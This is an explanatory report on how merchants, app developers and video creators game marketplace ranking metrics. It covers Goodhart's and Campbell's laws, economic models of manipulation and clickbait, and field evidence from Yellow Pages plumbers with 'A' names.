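# How sellers game marketplace metrics: evidence from retail, app stores and content platforms

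## How platforms score sellers and what counts as gaming

Online marketplaces, app stores and video platforms hold far more items than any customer could look through. In a risk assessment required by European Union law, Amazon (2023) put the number of products in its European store at hundreds of millions. Each company therefore ranks the items it shows, and the ranking strongly affects who earns money. The companies compute it from things they can count, such as purchases, star ratings, downloads and minutes watched. Sellers, who here include merchants, app developers, authors and video makers, can climb the ranking by offering something better or by raising the counts in some easier way. This report defines gaming as effort that raises a count without a matching benefit to buyers, whether or not it breaks a rule.

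### From buyer value to revenue

Buyer value is how much better off a person is for having chosen an item, judged with full information. It affects behaviour, because people who like a kettle tend to rate it well and people who hate it send it back. The platform combines these signals into a score that sets the item's position on the page, and a better position brings more revenue. The platform then includes the new sales in the data for the next score, so an early lead can grow.

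Position appears to have a strong effect on revenue. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the company's own account, says that recommendations account for more viewing on YouTube than channel subscriptions or search. Marketplace Pulse's *Can You Trust a Product Review on Amazon* notes that reviews help determine search rank on Amazon, so a seller with more and better reviews can outrank competitors as well as impress the shoppers who read them.

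Platforms rank sellers using proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for buyer value, because they cannot observe buyer value itself. Amazon records the sale of a kettle, for example, but only the buyer learns whether it still works a year later, and few buyers come back to report it. With a vitamin pill, even the buyer may never learn whether it worked.

Amazon, Apple and Google publish the general factors they use to rank products and apps but not the weights, so sellers have to guess how much each factor counts. Amazon's search results take into account how often customers bought an item, how well its title and description match the query, its availability and its shipping cost. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists the number and quality of ratings and reviews, downloads, launch date and how well the app's text matches the search. Google lists ratings,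 reviews and engagement, meaning recorded user activity, for its Play store.

YouTube is unusually frank about how its measures of viewer satisfaction fell short. It once treated a click as a good sign that a viewer would be satisfied. By 2011 the company had noticed that a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage might click on several videos whose thumbnails promised the match, only to find someone talking about it. In 2012 it added watch time. But people also watch videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who skip the survey. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that YouTube still used clicks and watch time alongside the surveys.

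Even the survey is a proxy for buyer value, because buyer value requires full information and a viewer may not have it. For example, a viewer may report great satisfaction with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The table lists the main proxies and one way each fails.

| Where | Proxy metric | What it stands for | One way it comes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Number of purchases | Shoppers want the item | The seller places sham orders for its own goods (brushing) |
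| Retail | Star ratings and reviews | Buyers liked the item after using it | The seller pays for the reviews |
| App stores | Downloads | People want the app | The developer pays people to install it (incentivised installs) |
| App stores | Ratings | Users like the app | The app asks for a rating only after the user wins a game |
| Content platforms | Clicks | The viewer expects to enjoy the video | The thumbnail promises footage that the video lacks |
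| Content platforms | Watch time | The viewer found the time well spent | The viewer regrets the evening |
| Content platforms | Shares | The viewer thought the video worth passing on | Some people share everything, including videos they rate at one star |

Some failures in the table can occur without any seller gaming the metric, because users' behaviour doesn't always reflect what they value. Participants in research by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, described watching "guilty pleasures" on YouTube that they did not want the site to recommend again.

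### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a paper on UK monetary policy for a 1975 conference in Sydney, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia the next year, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was describing a correlation that stops holding when an authority tries to use it for control. Strathern's version is broader and catchier, and leaves open how the measure goes bad.

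Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar argument in a 1976 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (reprinted 2011). He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it is to "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. His best example is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could put off recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. Plea bargaining could also raise it, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

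Manheim (2018) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system fail when the rules change, while Campbell was looking at participants who try to exploit the metric. On that reading, Campbell's law fits marketplaces better. It also covers cases where gaming an indicator makes the underlying activity worse, as when the burglar is released early, in addition to making the indicator less accurate.

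### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways metrics fail into four variants. They call the goal G, the metric M, and whoever chooses the metric the regulator. In a marketplace, G is buyer value, M is the score, and the regulator is the platform.

The regressional variant requires only noise in the metric. Let M = G + noise, where M is an item's score and G is its value, and pick the items with the highest M. Those items will tend to have high value but also lucky noise, so their value will on average fall short of their score. If value and noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around zero with equal spread, an item that scores 2 has an expected value of only 1. This happens when a platform sorts desk lamps by average rating and some lamps have only four ratings each. Several of the lamps at the top are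 there because their four raters happened to be generous. Every inexact metric has this problem, but a platform can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian statistics, which for the lamps means pulling scores based on few ratings towards the average.

How much harm the noise does depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if the noise follows a power law, so that enormous errors occasionally occur, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower value. This result comes from a very simple mathematical model, but a market where most sellers buy no sham orders and a few buy thousands could plausibly produce errors of the second kind.

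In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the ordinary range but fails outside it. If a viewer watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and only a few seconds of commentary, the highlights were fairly clearly the better recommendation. A sixth hour of viewing on a sleepless night tells us much less about quality, yet a ranking that maximises watch time will favour whatever keeps the viewer watching that long. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. A rule learned from ordinary cases may be too simple to apply to extreme ones, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a gale stronger than it was designed for.

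The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal. In Manheim's classroom example, pupils who sit at the front tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils forward will probably find only that seating no longer predicts grades. The same problem arises in a marketplace when a platform puts an item at the top of the page and then counts the resulting purchases as evidence that people like it. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) raises a related problem for anyone auditing Amazon, which is that the way a shop presents its options can shape the preferences shoppers express.

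The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, an agent starts with a goal G<sub>A0</sub>, and the regulator's incentive changes it to G<sub>A0</sub> + M<sub>R</sub>, where M<sub>R</sub> is the regulator's metric. The agent then looks for another cause of M<sub>R</sub>, one that the regulator ignored or assumed was constant, and increases it. For example, a merchant who wants profit finds that ratings are profitable because they affect rank, and that paying reviewers can raise ratings just as the product itself can.

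Seller gaming is mostly this last kind. The platform rewards a high score with a better position, so the seller finds the easiest way to raise the score. Sellers also use the other variants. A video maker who pads a ten-minute idea to forty minutes exploits an extremal weakness in watch time, and a merchant who launches twenty near-identical listings and keeps the one with the luckiest early ratings takes advantage of random variation. But the regressional and causal variants also occur without gaming, so a poor product at the top of a page doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

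*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier list of the same four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The breadth matters for marketplaces because a misleading thumbnail and a ring of paid reviewers both count as adversarial.

### Improvement, lawful gaming and fraud

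Sellers can raise their scores through real improvement, lawful gaming or fraud. For example, a merchant's kettle averages 3.9 stars because the lid starts to leak after a week. Redesigning the lid would be real improvement. Emailing every customer on the second day to ask for a rating, before the leak begins, would be lawful gaming, because it breaks no law and does nothing for the buyer. Buying fifty five-star reviews from strangers would be fraud, because it deceives shoppers about whose opinions they are reading. All three raise the score, perhaps by the same amount. A fake review is one that somebody bought or invented, or that an interested party wrote, and that appears as a customer's own opinion.

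Raising a score counts as improvement if buyers gain and as gaming if they don't. Gaming is fraud if the seller deceives someone or breaks the law. The score alone can't be used to tell these apart, because each can produce the same number.

Platforms can also change what counts as gaming while sellers' conduct stays the same. For years, sellers on Amazon commonly gave away products in return for reviews, until Amazon banned the practice. About a year later, the trade analyst Marketplace Pulse had the impression that such reviews were as common as before, but without the label that had let shoppers spot them. It gave no count. Even so, the example suggests that whether a practice breaks the rules and whether it harms buyers are separate questions.

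Improvement and gaming are hard to separate because much of sellers' effort does some of both. A clearer product title helps people find what they want, but adding ten more keywords makes the product appear in more searches and helps hardly anyone. Economists model this as a seller dividing effort between the product and the score.

Good new sellers also face the cold-start problem, which is the difficulty of being chosen before they have any ratings or sales. Without a record, a seller has no score, so it ranks low, attracts few buyers and struggles to build a record. Marketplace Pulse describes how this affected merchants who launched their own brands on Amazon. Customers would not try an unknown product "even at a great price", and product launch guides came to routinely include a section on getting reviews. A good newcomer that inflates its early numbers may therefore help later shoppers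 by making itself easier to find, but a bad newcomer can use the same tactic, and shoppers cannot tell which is which. Sellers can also gain visibility openly, through advertising. Amazon argues that its ads help shoppers discover unknown products, and it labels them "Sponsored", though sales that begin with an ad presumably still feed the purchase counts behind the ordinary ranking.

### What each kind of evidence can show

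Sellers rarely admit to gaming a metric, and researchers have studied the practice in several ways. Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when rewarding high scores will lower quality, but not whether those assumptions hold on an actual platform. Field data, such as ranks, prices and reviews collected from live sites, can show how common a practice is and what tends to accompany it, but it is harder to establish cause from them. If a product's sales drop after its seller buys reviews, for example, the seller may have bought them because the product was already failing.

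Natural experiments give stronger evidence of cause by using an event or rule that affects some sellers but not others. One such design, which Campbell recommended for social programmes, is regression discontinuity. When a strict cut-off on a score decides who receives something, researchers compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. If an app store gave a badge to every app rated 4.5 stars or higher, apps rated 4.49 and 4.51 would be nearly alike except for the badge.

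Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated one. Suppose sales of suspect products fall from 100 a day to 70 after a crackdown on fake reviews in one country, while sales of similar products in a country without a crackdown fall from 100 to 90. The estimated effect of the crackdown is a loss of 20 sales a day, the difference between the two declines. This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the crackdown.

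In a randomised experiment, chance decides which shoppers see the gamed signal, so the signal is the only systematic cause of a difference in what they buy. Dropout can still bias the result. Campbell cites an American income-support experiment in which 25.3% of the control group dropped out over three years, against 6.5% of the best-paid group, a gap large enough to create a false effect. He still thought such biases were considerably smaller than those from casually chosen comparison groups. Shopping experiments that use a mock store are also limited because a bad choice may have little consequence for the participant.

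Enforcement records (court filings, settlements and counts of removals) prove that particular sellers did particular things, often in detail that no dataset contains, but they are poor measures of how much gaming goes on. Campbell noted that for many crimes, a change in the recorded rate reflects a change in police activity, and the same is true of gaming. Amazon says it reported more than 23,000 social media groups for facilitating fake reviews in 2022, but a higher number the next year could mean that there were more groups or that Amazon searched harder. A company's figures about its own reforms need extra care because, as Campbell (1969) warned in *Reforms as Experiments*, an administration committed in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure".

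Finally, simulations use AI agents as buyers and sellers in an artificial market. Researchers can run the same market hundreds of times and change one rule, which no live platform allows. The results describe how those agents behave under those rules, and more justification is needed to apply them to human shoppers. Less is needed when customers have AI agents shop for them.

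## Formal models of sellers who respond to a score

Economists studied this problem in schools and offices long before online marketplaces ranked products. An employer who can measure only part of a job must decide how strongly to reward that part, and a platform that ranks sellers by a score faces much the same decision.

### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing.

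In the model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort among several tasks, and a principal (the school) pays a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever it can measure. Suppose the school can measure task 1, teaching basic skills, but not task 2. The best rate for task 1 then has the same sign as B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls. It can fall to zero even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

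Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of that attention. Any bonus for speed shifts all the builder's effort to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage. The fixed wage works only because the model's builder takes some pleasure in the job and will do some careful work without a bonus.

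Sellers presumably have their own reasons to make decent products, since a satisfied customer may come back. But a marketplace can't really pay a fixed wage, because some item has to be at the top of the page. The nearest equivalent is to make position depend less on the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the activities that compete with the unmeasured task. For a marketplace, that could mean banning tricks instead of weakening the reward for a high score.

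Whether strong incentives are safe also depends on who owns the business. The managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that a franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to protect it. By the same logic, strong rewards for rank are safer with an established brand than with a seller who plans to abandon the account in three months.

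### A worked example with tricks

The teacher in this model neglects something useful, whereas a seller who games a score may do something harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly mention manipulation of the measure, using accounting figures as an example. A small model of a seller shows how such manipulation works.

A seller chooses a level of quality q, which costs q²/2, and a level of tricks g, which costs kg²/2. The number k is therefore the expense of tricks relative to quality. The platform's score is q + g, because it cannot tell the two apart, and each point earns the seller w through a better position. The seller maximises

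w(q + g) − q²/2 − kg²/2.

It adds quality until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which gives q = w. Doing the same with tricks gives g = w/k. If each unit of tricks costs buyers δ, buyer value is

q − δg = w(1 − δ/k).

Let δ be 0.5. When tricks cost as much as quality (k = 1), buyer value is 0.5w, so stronger rewards help buyers. When tricks cost a quarter as much (k = 0.25), the seller uses four times as many and buyer value is −w, so doubling the reward doubles the harm. Buyers break even when k = δ, where the cost of tricks equals the damage they do.

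A platform could not detect this from the score, which equals 2w in the first market and 5w in the second. If it watched only the score, it would conclude that the second market was doing much better.

The best reward must also account for sellers' costs, since money spent on tricks is wasted. Subtracting those costs from buyer value and maximising the result gives w = (k − δ)/(k + 1). With k = 1, the best reward is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if tricks were harmless but still wasteful. With k = 0.25, the formula gives a negative value, so the platform does best by offering no reward.

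This example makes rewards look better than the teacher model does in one respect. The seller puts the same effort into quality however easy tricks are, because working on one doesn't make the other harder. If both took time from the same working day, tricks would leave less time for quality, in addition to harming buyers directly.

### Strategic classification

A platform chooses what earns a point as well as how much a point is worth. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this choice as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and a player called Contestant sees the rule and may alter an application before submitting it. The paper opens with the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic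 with unread books.

In this model, the applicant, called Contestant, gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and so will alter the application whenever turning a rejection into an acceptance costs less than 2. Jury, which decides whom to accept, wants to classify the original application correctly. Jury has a near-optimal strategy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the price of the extra books an applicant buys to look stronger. The strategy is to raise the acceptance threshold by the amount that applicants can fake for less than 2.

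Suppose a marketplace wants to feature only sellers with more than 50 honest reviews. Being featured is worth 2 to a seller and a fake review costs 0.1, so no seller gains by buying 20 or more fakes. If the marketplace sets the bar at 70 reviews, it admits all the sellers it wants and no others. But a seller with 55 honest reviews now has to buy 15 fakes to get in. The marketplace's payoff in the model counts only accuracy, so it leaves out both this wasted spending and the effect on shoppers who read the fakes.

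The problem gets much harder when costs are more complicated. Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do this in every case unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, finding a rule that is only locally optimal is also hard. These are worst-case results, so a platform may well find a decent rule for the cases it meets.

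Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They used 15 features of each review and roughly guessed how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. A spammer who removes a phone number or a link loses much of the point of the message, but can add words with little effort. The method beat a standard classifier with even a small amount of gaming, including when the guesses were substantially wrong. The spam was real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, so the experiment is better evidence that the method tolerates bad guesses than that it would work on Apontador.

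### When a score can draw out real effort

Hardt and colleagues treat every response to the rule as gaming. They would count a merchant who redesigns a leaking lid to get better ratings as a manipulator, although marketplaces want such improvements. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for both gaming and real improvement. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator can see the features but not the actions. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when there is a scoring rule that leads the agent to choose the actions the evaluator wants.

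One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visitors. The owner can pay for good reviews, pay people to check in, or improve the restaurant, which raises both metrics. They give numbers for a parallel case, a student who can study or cheat. Applied to the restaurant, those numbers mean that an hour spent on better cooking adds 2 to each metric, an hour spent buying reviews adds 3 to the rating, and an hour spent buying check-ins adds 3 to visits.

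If the site scored only one of the metrics, an hour of cheating would raise the score more than an hour of cooking. But if the site gives the two metrics equal weight, an hour of cooking earns 2 points and an hour of either form of cheating earns 1.5. Assuming that the metrics rise in proportion to effort, cooking remains the best choice as long as neither metric carries more than two-thirds of the weight.

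Now suppose the tricks get better and an hour of either adds 5. The owner can replace an hour of cooking with 0.4 hours of buying reviews and 0.4 hours of buying check-ins. Both metrics stay where they were, and the owner can spend the remaining 0.2 hours raising them further, so no choice of weights can prevent this substitution.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If the agent can replace the desired effort with a mix of other actions that takes less effort and lowers no feature, no rule will induce the desired effort, provided that the rule never penalises an agent for doing better on every feature. If no such replacement exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough. A more elaborate formula therefore gives a platform no advantage for this purpose. The platform needs metrics that all improve when the product does, but that tricks can improve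 only one at a time. Return rates and repeat purchases look like good candidates to add to star ratings, because paying for reviews does not stop real customers from returning the product.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and that the agent knows the rule and responds perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) partly relaxes these assumptions by studying agents who may not fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another. These agents are closer to sellers on Amazon, who know the general factors but not the weights. Hardt and colleagues, like Kleinberg and Raghavan, think that keeping the rule secret is not a robust defence, because outsiders can learn it by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

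### Whether good or bad firms manipulate more

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) adds buyers who read the reviews and suspect that some are fake, which these scoring models leave out. Firms in its model can post anonymous praise of their own products, at a cost, in a forum where honest customers also post. This manipulation makes the forum more informative if firms with higher true quality do more of it, and less informative if firms with lower true quality do.

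Suppose honest ratings would average 4.0 stars for a good blender and 3.5 for a poor one, but each has so few ratings that the averages are noisy. If the good blender's seller adds 0.4 stars by manipulation and the poor blender's seller adds 0.1, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.8 and is easier for buyers to distinguish from the noise. If the poor blender's seller adds 0.4 and the good blender's seller adds 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.2. Buyers who know that sellers inflate their ratings can discount the general inflation in both cases, but in the second the ratings are much less useful for telling the blenders apart.

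In Dellarocas's model, whether better or worse firms manipulate more depends on how a firm's quality affects its gain from extra manipulation, net of cost. If better firms gain more from an extra unit of manipulation, the payoff is "supermodular" and there are equilibria in which they manipulate more. If they gain less, the payoff is "submodular" and worse firms can manipulate more.

Even informative manipulation may be wasteful. Dellarocas finds that in a broad class of cases, if honest opinions are precise enough, every type of firm and society as a whole would be better off if nobody could manipulate. But a firm that stopped alone would lose out, because buyers expect inflation and would discount its honest rating. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste, and as the amount of honest content grows, firms gain more from these filters than consumers do.

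In *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, Mayzlin (2006) models a market in which the firm with the worse product promotes more. The paper opens with a 1999 campaign in which employees of the marketing company Electric Artists posted on Britney Spears fan boards to recommend a new singer, Christina Aguilera. In the model, two firms sell rival products at the same price. Informed customers post honest praise of the better product, and each firm can add anonymous praise of its own. A new buyer reads one message at random and follows its recommendation if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

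Honest customers already do much of the better firm's promotion, so another paid message is worth less to it than to its rival. The worse firm therefore buys more messages. Suppose the better product has 10 honest messages and 2 paid ones, while the worse product has 6 paid ones. A buyer then sees a correct recommendation 12 times out of 18. The forum is still worth reading, but without paid messages every recommendation would have been correct. Paid messages do less damage as the number of honest ones grows, and once there are enough honest messages, neither firm buys any.

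Much of the disagreement between these predictions comes from different assumptions about repeat purchases. In the older advertising models that Mayzlin contrasts with her own, a good firm gains more than a bad one from winning a customer, because the customer comes back or tells friends. Mayzlin had albums and films in mind, which people rarely buy twice. Good sellers might therefore manipulate more than poor ones in the market for coffee beans, while poor sellers might manipulate more in the market for gadgets that people buy only once. A good newcomer with no honest reviews yet also differs from an established firm whose customers already praise it.

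### A game between content creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, apply similar ideas to platforms that rank content by engagement. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality q and its level of tricks g, such as clickbait or needless outrage. In the simplest version of the model:

- The item costs the creator q + γg to make, where γ is between 0 and 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.
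- Its engagement is q + g, because a click or a retweet counts the same whatever caused it.
- Its value to a user is q − g/t + α. The number t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of an item made with no effort at all.

The game then runs in four steps. The creators choose their items without seeing each other's. A user arrives. The platform excludes items with negative value to that user and recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. The user consumes it if it is at least as good as doing something else, and the creator of the recommended item earns 1.

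Take two creators, with t = 1 and α = 0. A user will accept an item only if its quality, q, is at least as high as its level of tricks, g. Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, so a creator uses as many as the user will tolerate and sets g = q. The item then costs (1 + γ)q. If either creator settled on one level, the other could beat it by doing slightly more, so both choose at random. In equilibrium, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5, for example, an item of quality 1/3 costs 0.5 and wins half the time, so it breaks even on average, as does every other choice in the range.

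The equilibrium explains the first of the paper's four main results, that quality and tricks rise together when all users have the same tolerance. Better content can include more clickbait before the user gives up on it. A well-researched video with an absurd thumbnail roughly fits this prediction.

Immorlica and colleagues checked this on data from a survey that had asked 1,730 people about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological Twitter feeds. They measured tricks by the anger that readers saw in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The two had a weak positive correlation, with a coefficient of 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the coefficient was 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

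This is weak evidence. Likes are themselves a proxy metric, and anger may attract them directly, which would produce the correlation even if quality had nothing to do with it. Many other emotions, including positive ones, were also positively correlated with likes. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be weak because readers use the anger scale differently, which is plausible but wouldn't fix the problem with likes.

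The second and most surprising result is that, when users are equally tolerant, making tricks harder lowers the average quality that users consume. In the example with two creators, this average is (2/3)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 when tricks take no effort (γ = 0) to 0.44 when γ = 0.5.

The third result is that ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than choosing at random among acceptable items, if all users have the same tolerance and effortless content has some value to them (α is positive). With random choice, creators have no reason to add tricks or quality, so users get plain content worth α. With engagement ranking, if tricks take no effort, creators add them until that value is gone. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them. Immorlica and colleagues construct examples of each in a version of the model based on watch time.

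The fourth result is that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This requires users who differ widely in their tolerance for tricks. A creator who chooses the right mix of quality and tricks for one group can't compete well for the others, so with N groups each creator can hope to win only about 1/N of the audience and invests less. Ranking by quality makes everyone compete for the whole audience. If all users are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. A platform would struggle to rank by quality because it cannot observe quality directly, though Immorlica and colleagues suggest that it could approximate such a ranking by asking some users for feedback.

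### Why costlier tricks help in one model and hurt in another

In the worked example, raising the cost of tricks, k, helped buyers because it reduced tricks without changing quality, which the seller set at q = w regardless of k. The creators' game differs because competition drives a creator to spend, on average, as much on an item as it earns from it, and the user's limited patience ties tricks to quality. When tricks cost more, they take a larger share of that spending and leave less for quality.

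But buyer value depends on the tricks as well as on the quality consumed. The table shows averages for the item the user consumes, calculated from the paper's equilibrium formulas for two creators with t = 1 and α = 1.

| Ranking method | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
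| Engagement | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

As tricks get harder, quality falls sharply, but users end up better off because the tricks decline even more. The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to, since making tricks harder raises the value that people get in both, at least with these numbers. If α is zero in the creators' game, the user gets nothing at any γ, and making tricks harder only reduces the effort that goes into content.

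From their second result, Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could improve the quality people consume by publishing its metric, since creators would no longer waste effort finding out what to game. They may be right about quality, but in the table, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0 raises quality from 0.01 to 0.67 and leaves users with nothing, so quality alone seems a poor reason to make gaming easier.

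The game also assumes that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Shoppers often don't know this. Someone scrolling past a lurid headline may come close, but someone buying a vitamin pill with 400 fake reviews does not, so the seller has no need to add quality to make buyers tolerate the fakes. The worked example, in which nothing ties tricks to quality, seems to fit that sale better.

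*After One-Click Video* (2026) presents a toy model closer to this second situation. Its platform tests new videos on trial viewers, which measures the appeal of the cover and first three seconds but not the value of the rest. Mass producers make videos that barely pass the test. When they triple the amount of new content, good videos make up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism works even if viewers are fooled only long enough for the trial to count them.

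None of these models covers a platform that profits from tolerating fakes, and they leave two questions that only data can answer. The first is which sellers game the score. Dellarocas shows that manipulation can inform or mislead buyers depending on which sellers do it, so settling the question requires evidence on who buys reviews. The second is whether making gaming harder helps buyers, which depends on how much sellers cut back on tricks, how the quality of their products changes, and whether buyers can recognise a trick before they buy.

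## Field data on businesses that game alphabetical and price order

Printed phone directories listed businesses alphabetically, and the price comparison site Pricewatch listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. Both rules were public and used a single input, so sellers knew what would move them up. Researchers can also see the gaming directly, as when a plumber trades under the name A-AAAA Sewer & Drains. These cases therefore give unusually clear evidence on which sellers game a ranking.

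### Plumbers in the Yellow Pages

Alphabetical order is unrelated to quality until businesses start choosing their names to suit it, as many did. In *“A” Business by Any Other Name* (McDevitt, 2011), about 21% of plumbing firms and 46% of locksmiths in the city of Chicago had a name beginning with "A" or a number, compared with 8.3% of all Illinois businesses.

McDevitt took 2,670 plumbing names from a 2008 business database and traced them to 2,293 separate firms in Illinois. He then counted the complaints about each firm over three years at the Better Business Bureau, which handles disputes between customers and companies. The 295 firms with an "A" name, meaning one that starts with "A" or a number, averaged 1.34 complaints, more than five times the average of 0.25 for the others. McDevitt (2014), the published version, reports a similar ratio.

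A small group of firms accounts for much of this gap. The typical plumber had no complaints, but the 88 firms that used several names, including at least one "A" name, averaged 3.8 each. They made up 4% of the firms and drew about 37% of the complaints. Firms with only one name averaged 0.30 complaints if it was an "A" name and 0.18 if it was not. After adjusting for staff numbers, advertising, age and location, McDevitt found that "A" firms had 3.4 times as many complaints as others. Adjusting for the use of several names as well reduced the ratio to 2, so an "A" name by itself is a weaker warning than the first ratio suggests.

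The "A" firms had about as many employees as other firms and did not receive significantly more online reviews, which suggests that their additional complaints did not come simply from doing more jobs. Across 21 American cities, plumbers with "A" names averaged 2.8 stars on the review site Yelp, compared with 3.7 for other plumbers. Illinois restaurants showed no such difference, perhaps because few people choose a restaurant by calling the first one in the phone book.

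McDevitt also phoned every listing for a price and got quotes from 543 firms. For a two-hour job, "A" firms quoted about $21 more than comparable firms, or 8.4% of the average price in the Chicago area. The quotes may differ from final bills, so a plumber who quoted a low hourly rate and then worked slowly would look cheaper than he was.

### Why some customers call the first plumber anyway

McDevitt explains these findings by differences in customers' search costs. In his model, calling the first listing takes no effort, while finding a better plumber further down takes time. Searching is worth the time for a large job but not for a small one. Every plumber charges a fixed fee for coming, plus an amount proportional to the size of the job for finishing it.

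The following example uses invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions. A good plumber finishes 95% of jobs and a poor one 60%. A homeowner has a small job worth $200 and a landlord has a large one worth $400. Plumbers at the top of the list charge $32 to visit, then $64 for finishing the small job or $128 for finishing the large one. Plumbers further down charge $20 to visit, then $40 or $80, but finding one takes $100 worth of the customer's time. The table shows what each person gains or earns on average. A plumber at the top gets the small job, and one further down gets the large job.

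| | Top of the list | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner's net gain | $50 | $32 |
| Landlord's net gain | $131 | $184 |
| Poor plumber's earnings | $70 | $68 |
| Good plumber's earnings | $93 | $96 |

The homeowner and the poor plumber do better at the top of the list, while the landlord and the good plumber do better further down. A good plumber has no reason to copy the "A" name, because fixing a burst pipe would take time away from the landlord's building. A poor plumber relies more on the fixed fee because he often fails to finish the job.

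The homeowner in this model knows that the first plumber is probably worse and more expensive, but still prefers to stop searching. Anyone can see that an "A" name is a trick, and customers with enough at stake can avoid it. In Dellarocas's and Mayzlin's models of fake praise, by contrast, buyers cannot tell which messages are honest.

The model also predicts more "A" names in larger cities, because a longer list takes longer to search. In Illinois, 15.7% of plumbing firms serving the Chicago area used one, compared with about 8% elsewhere. Across American counties, the share of plumbing firms with "A" names rose steadily with market size, but the share of beauty salons did not. Around Chicago, "A" firms had 4.9 times as many complaints as other firms, compared with 2.8 times elsewhere. This supports the search-cost explanation fairly well, though big cities differ from small towns in other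 ways. For example, word of a bad plumber probably travels further in a small town.

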